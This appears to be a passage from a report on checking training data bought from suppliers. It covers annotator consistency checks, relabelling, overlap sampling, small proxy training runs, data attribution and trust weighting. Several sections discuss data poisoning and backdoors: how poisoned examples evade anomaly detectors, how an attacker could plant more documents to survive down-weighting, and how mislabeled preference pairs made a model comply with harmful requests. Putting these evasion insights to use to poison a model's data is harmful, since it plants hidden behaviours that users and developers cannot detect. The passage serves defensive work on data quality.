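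Preference judgements often have no correct answer, so a buyer can't always check annotators by hiding questions with known answers among their tasks. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses an alternative, which is to show annotators the same pair of answers twice and see whether they choose the same one. Over a wide range of sample sizes, this worked better than comparing annotators' choices with those of experts, especially when people were evenly split between the two answers. It would not expose an annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that the link between the quality of preference labels and the performance of the resulting model is unclear, so a developer can't easily tell what better labels are worth.

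If the developer buys finished labels, it can pay a second firm to relabel a sample. Reviewers mostly find mistakes that were missed the first time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people marking errors in machine translations found more on average in a second pass, even when reviewing their own work. In the first pass, they found 2.7 times as many errors as automatic systems did, so software alone would be a poor substitute for the second firm.

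The second firm makes mistakes too, and the developer can measure them by adding control items whose labels it knows to be right or wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of errors in image benchmarks, uses this correction for automatic judges:

true error rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Here *q* is the share of all labels that the checker flags, *d* is the share of wrong labels it flags, and *f* is the share of right labels it flags. Suppose the second firm flags 12% of V's labels and, among the control items, flags 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. V's error rate is then (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9%. The correction needs a reasonably good checker. On one benchmark, the judges flagged only 7% of wrong labels and 1% of right ones, so a small error in either figure would change the answer a lot.

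Language models can reduce the work of rechecking data by choosing which items people review. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) did this for two datasets that translate English sentences into logical formulas. The method worked because the models rarely flagged a correct formula as wrong, and the paper advises testing whether this holds on a small set before using the method elsewhere. A developer that rechecks only the flagged items will find mistakes with fewer checks, but it can't estimate V's error rate without also sampling the unflagged items.

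### Comparing the data with other copies

For web text, the developer can look up a sample of a few hundred pages in a public archive and compare them with V's versions, which should be enough to reveal widespread tampering. Most differences will be harmless, because A removes menus and site owners update their pages, but someone has to read the ones that change a fact or add a passage. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a short guide to safeguards, recommends hash checks and comparison across several sources, but gives no measurements of how well they work.

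To check for overlap between V's data and W's, the developer should sample both by keeping every document whose hash starts with, say, two zeros. Exact copies have the same hash, so they will be in both samples or neither. If the developer instead took separate random samples of 10,000 from two datasets containing the same million documents, the samples would share only about 100, and it might conclude that the datasets were mostly different.

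Finding reworded copies takes slower methods. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company looked for benchmark problems in its programming data. The company compared the wording, then used numerical representations of meaning to find likely paraphrases. A language model helped judge whether a training solution would solve a test problem with only mechanical changes.

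Overlap also affects what a dataset is worth to a particular buyer. Kumar and Singh (2026), in *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)*, propose a scoring method for companies that buy tables of data. The method rejects a dataset if an index of its overlap with the company's existing data exceeds 0.90, and otherwise compares models trained with and without the dataset. They tested the method on five invented purchases made from a public set of credit-card transactions. One purchase added two fraud-related columns to the 15 columns the company already had, but the model did not detectably improve. Only one of the five improved the model by a statistically significant amount.

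### Looking for unusual records

Anomaly filters are good at finding accidental damage. Reflection AI made its training runs exactly repeatable, so that when a model's prediction error suddenly jumped, engineers could trace the jump to particular batches. They used what they found to write filters for corrupted content, bad formatting and excessive repetition.

Deliberate poison is much harder to filter because an attacker can make it look ordinary. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers tried three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples that resembled normal ones. Most configurations found none of them, and the best missed more than half. Draganov and colleagues even trained a classifier on labelled examples of their own attack to sort data into five classes, one clean and four poisoned. It was right only about 30% of the time,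 compared with 20% for guessing.

### Training small models

A developer can also train small models with and without a supplier's data. For each source it considered, Reflection AI trained a small model on half new data and half data from its previous large training run. The large share makes a source's effects easier to see, but it may exaggerate them if the source will supply only 1% of the final training data.

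In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often small training runs lead to the right choice of data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, using 14 model sizes and three random starting points. When they compared two collections using models with 150 million parameters, the better one was also better for models with a billion parameters about 80% of the time. The smaller models needed about 2% of the computing power. Repeated runs of the same billion-parameter model could differ by a couple of percentage points by chance, so a developer should not drop V over a small difference in a single run.

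The settings used in small training runs also affect the results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 ways of preparing training text. In one comparison, slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, reversed which of two datasets looked better. At standard learning rates, the rankings from small models had a correlation below 0.75 with those from larger, carefully tuned models. Using much lower rates, which a developer can do at no extra cost, raised the correlation above 0.92.

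*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) similarly found that training data usually affects small and large models in the same way, even when the large ones use 175 times as much computing power. It also found that very small models can give misleading results. None of these studies tested whether small training runs reveal poisoned data, and a backdoored model can do well on ordinary benchmarks.

### Tracing bad behaviour to a supplier

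Data attribution works in the other direction, starting from something a model does and looking for the training examples responsible. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used it in a way that comes close to rating suppliers. They studied OLMo 2, an open model trained on 378,341 pairs of answers written by twenty other language models. Each pair had one preferred answer and one rejected answer.

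The model had almost always refused harmful requests that included a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, but after this training it complied with 7.6% of them. Many of the pairs responsible were mislabeled, with a harmful answer marked as better than a refusal.

Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by three methods, then retrained the model without the worst-ranked ones. The first method represented the unwanted behaviour as a direction in the model's internal activity and identified pairs that pushed the model in that direction. The second compared gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model. The third used a language model to rate how toxic the answers were. For each method, they also tried removing every pair associated with the four source models it linked most strongly to the unwanted behaviour.

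| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | Harmful replies without the worst 30,000 pairs | Harmful replies without four source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | $30 | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Gradients | $320 | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Language-model judge | $500 | 3.6% | 3.0% |

Removing 30,000 pairs at random left the rate at 6.7%. The best result, 1.2%, came from removing four of the 20 source models, chosen by a variant of the first method. That is an 85% reduction, but it probably required removing more than 30,000 pairs.

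Xiao and Aranguri compared the source models by calculating what percentage of each model's preferred answers ranked among the worst 3,000 pairs. A percentage avoids penalising a source for supplying a lot of data, and the developer could calculate the same figure for V and W. The costs in the table exclude retraining, and the study covered one bad behaviour in one family of models.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation that gradient methods need by using only the last four blocks of a small model. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips, which would cost about $20 at the price Xiao and Aranguri assumed. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. For a Qwen model, this lowered the success rate of one standard attack on its safety training from 47.7% to 37%.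 Removing the 20% that a language-model judge rated worst lowered it only to 47.3%. The model's general abilities were largely unaffected.

The gradients were less dependable for judging individual examples. In a test with 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples, an insecure sample scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time with one model but only 60.4% with another. The method is therefore more useful for reducing a general tendency than for accusing a supplier over one file.

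Attribution works best when the developer has already seen the bad behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) identified 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones with nearly 100% precision, but it started from a prompt that already produced a harmful response. A developer who didn't know a backdoor's trigger would have no such prompt. Xiao and Aranguri found the word-limit problem without specifying it in advance, by grouping changes in the model's behaviour and inspecting the groups. However, that problem appeared in ordinary conversations, unlike a backdoor with a secret trigger.

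### What to do with doubtful data

Tests often leave the developer with data that it can neither trust nor prove bad. It has four main options:

| Option | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Replacements are plentiful, or a few bad examples could do serious harm | Loses sound data, perhaps most of what exists in a rare language |
| Down-weight | Faults are common but random | Keeps every harmful example |
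| Quarantine | A test or a supplier's answer could soon settle the question | Delays training, and the data may go out of date |
| Accept | Faults would do little harm in the planned use | Leaves undiscovered faults in place |

Sometimes the developer can repair the data instead of deleting it. Xiao and Aranguri swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the worst 30,000 pairs, and harmful replies fell to 1.7%, compared with 2.9% when they deleted those pairs. But the model's score on a mathematics test dropped from 72.5% to about 68%, and swapping only 3,000 or 12,000 pairs worked less well than deleting them.

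The most direct test of giving less weight to less trusted data is small. *Towards trust-based data weighting in machine learning* (Murphy, Roedig and colleagues, 2023) used two tables of data. With the first, a model predicted California house prices from location and income. With the second, a model predicted the job type of a Portuguese bank's customers from their age, marital status, education and bank balance. The researchers trained each model on 80% of its table's entries and tested it on the rest.

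With clean data, the housing model had an R² of 0.824, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The banking model was right 41.12% of the time. The researchers then marked between 10% and 90% of the training entries as suspect, in steps of ten percentage points. In the housing data, each suspect entry had a 50% chance of having its recorded location shifted two degrees north, which could put an expensive city home in a cheap rural area. In the banking data, they gave each suspect entry a random job type.

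Researchers compared three ways to handle suspect entries: treating them the same as the others, discarding them, and giving them a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 10. Weighting generally did best in both tests. Discarding did little harm when few entries were suspect, but more as the remaining training set shrank. Treating all entries equally generally did worst.

However, the conditions favoured weighting. Murphy and colleagues knew which entries they might have altered, so every trust score was right. About half of the suspect housing entries were untouched, and the others still had the correct price and income, so discarding them lost a lot of good information. The banking result is harder to explain, because a random job type carries no information about the real one. The differences there were also small, with all results between 39% and 41.5%.

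The corruption was also random, while an attacker would choose changes for their effect, so it is doubtful that the result carries over to deliberate poisoning of language models. If the developer down-weighted suspect text by keeping a random tenth of it, about 25 of 250 poisoned documents would remain, probably too few for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied. But an attacker who expected this could plant 2,500. Nobody appears to have tested whether keeping all the documents and reducing their influence on each training step would work better.

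A wrong trust score could give poisoned data more influence. Suppose V supplies half of the data and has a high score, but an outsider has poisoned its files. Giving V's data a weight of 10 and everyone else's a weight of 1 would raise V's share of the total weight from 50% to 91% and nearly double the poison's share. Down-weighting is reasonable for noisy text, but the developer should exclude or quarantine data it suspects is poisoned.

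### Setting a cut-off

The right cut-off depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a batch is sound, *L* the loss from accepting an unsound batch, and *R* the loss from rejecting a sound one. Accepting the batch costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average and rejecting it costs *pR*, so the developer should accept it if

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *R*)

Suppose accepting an unsound batch would cost $60,000 in cleaning and retraining, and replacing a sound one would cost $20,000. The cut-off is then 60,000 / 80,000, or 0.75. V's batch has a 0.684 chance of being sound, so accepting it would cost $18,960 on average and rejecting it $13,680. If the developer must decide immediately, it should reject the batch.

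It could also quarantine the batch and test it. Suppose a $1,000 test catches 80% of unsound batches and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. The chance that V's batch is sound would rise to 0.91 if it passed and drop to 0.12 if it failed. Accepting the batch only if it passes would cost $5,476 on average, including the test. That is about $8,200 less than rejecting the batch outright, so testing is worthwhile if the delay costs less than $8,200.

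Scores are much less useful when the possible loss is very large. If a backdoor could cost $10 million, the cut-off would rise to 0.998. Under the beta rule, V would need about 500 flawless deliveries to reach that score, and the developer would have to be sure it hadn't missed a fault in any of them.

The formula also requires *p* to be a real probability, which many trust scores are not. The framework from Kumar and Singh, for example, rejects any dataset whose Trust Index is below 0.70. The index is

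0.40 × provenance + 0.30 × freshness + 0.20 × completeness + 0.10 × (1 − error rate)

Kumar and Singh describe the weights as conventions and do not derive the 0.70 threshold from costs or past purchases. A dataset in which every record fails validation can still score 0.90 if it is recent, complete and well documented. A complete, error-free and fully documented historical archive scores exactly 0.70 because it gets nothing for freshness, so one unresolved question about its provenance would lead to rejection.

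Their case study did not test this 0.70 cut-off. The credit-card data had no provenance records, so they made up Trust Index values for the five purchases. All five were between 0.77 and 0.90, so none was rejected.
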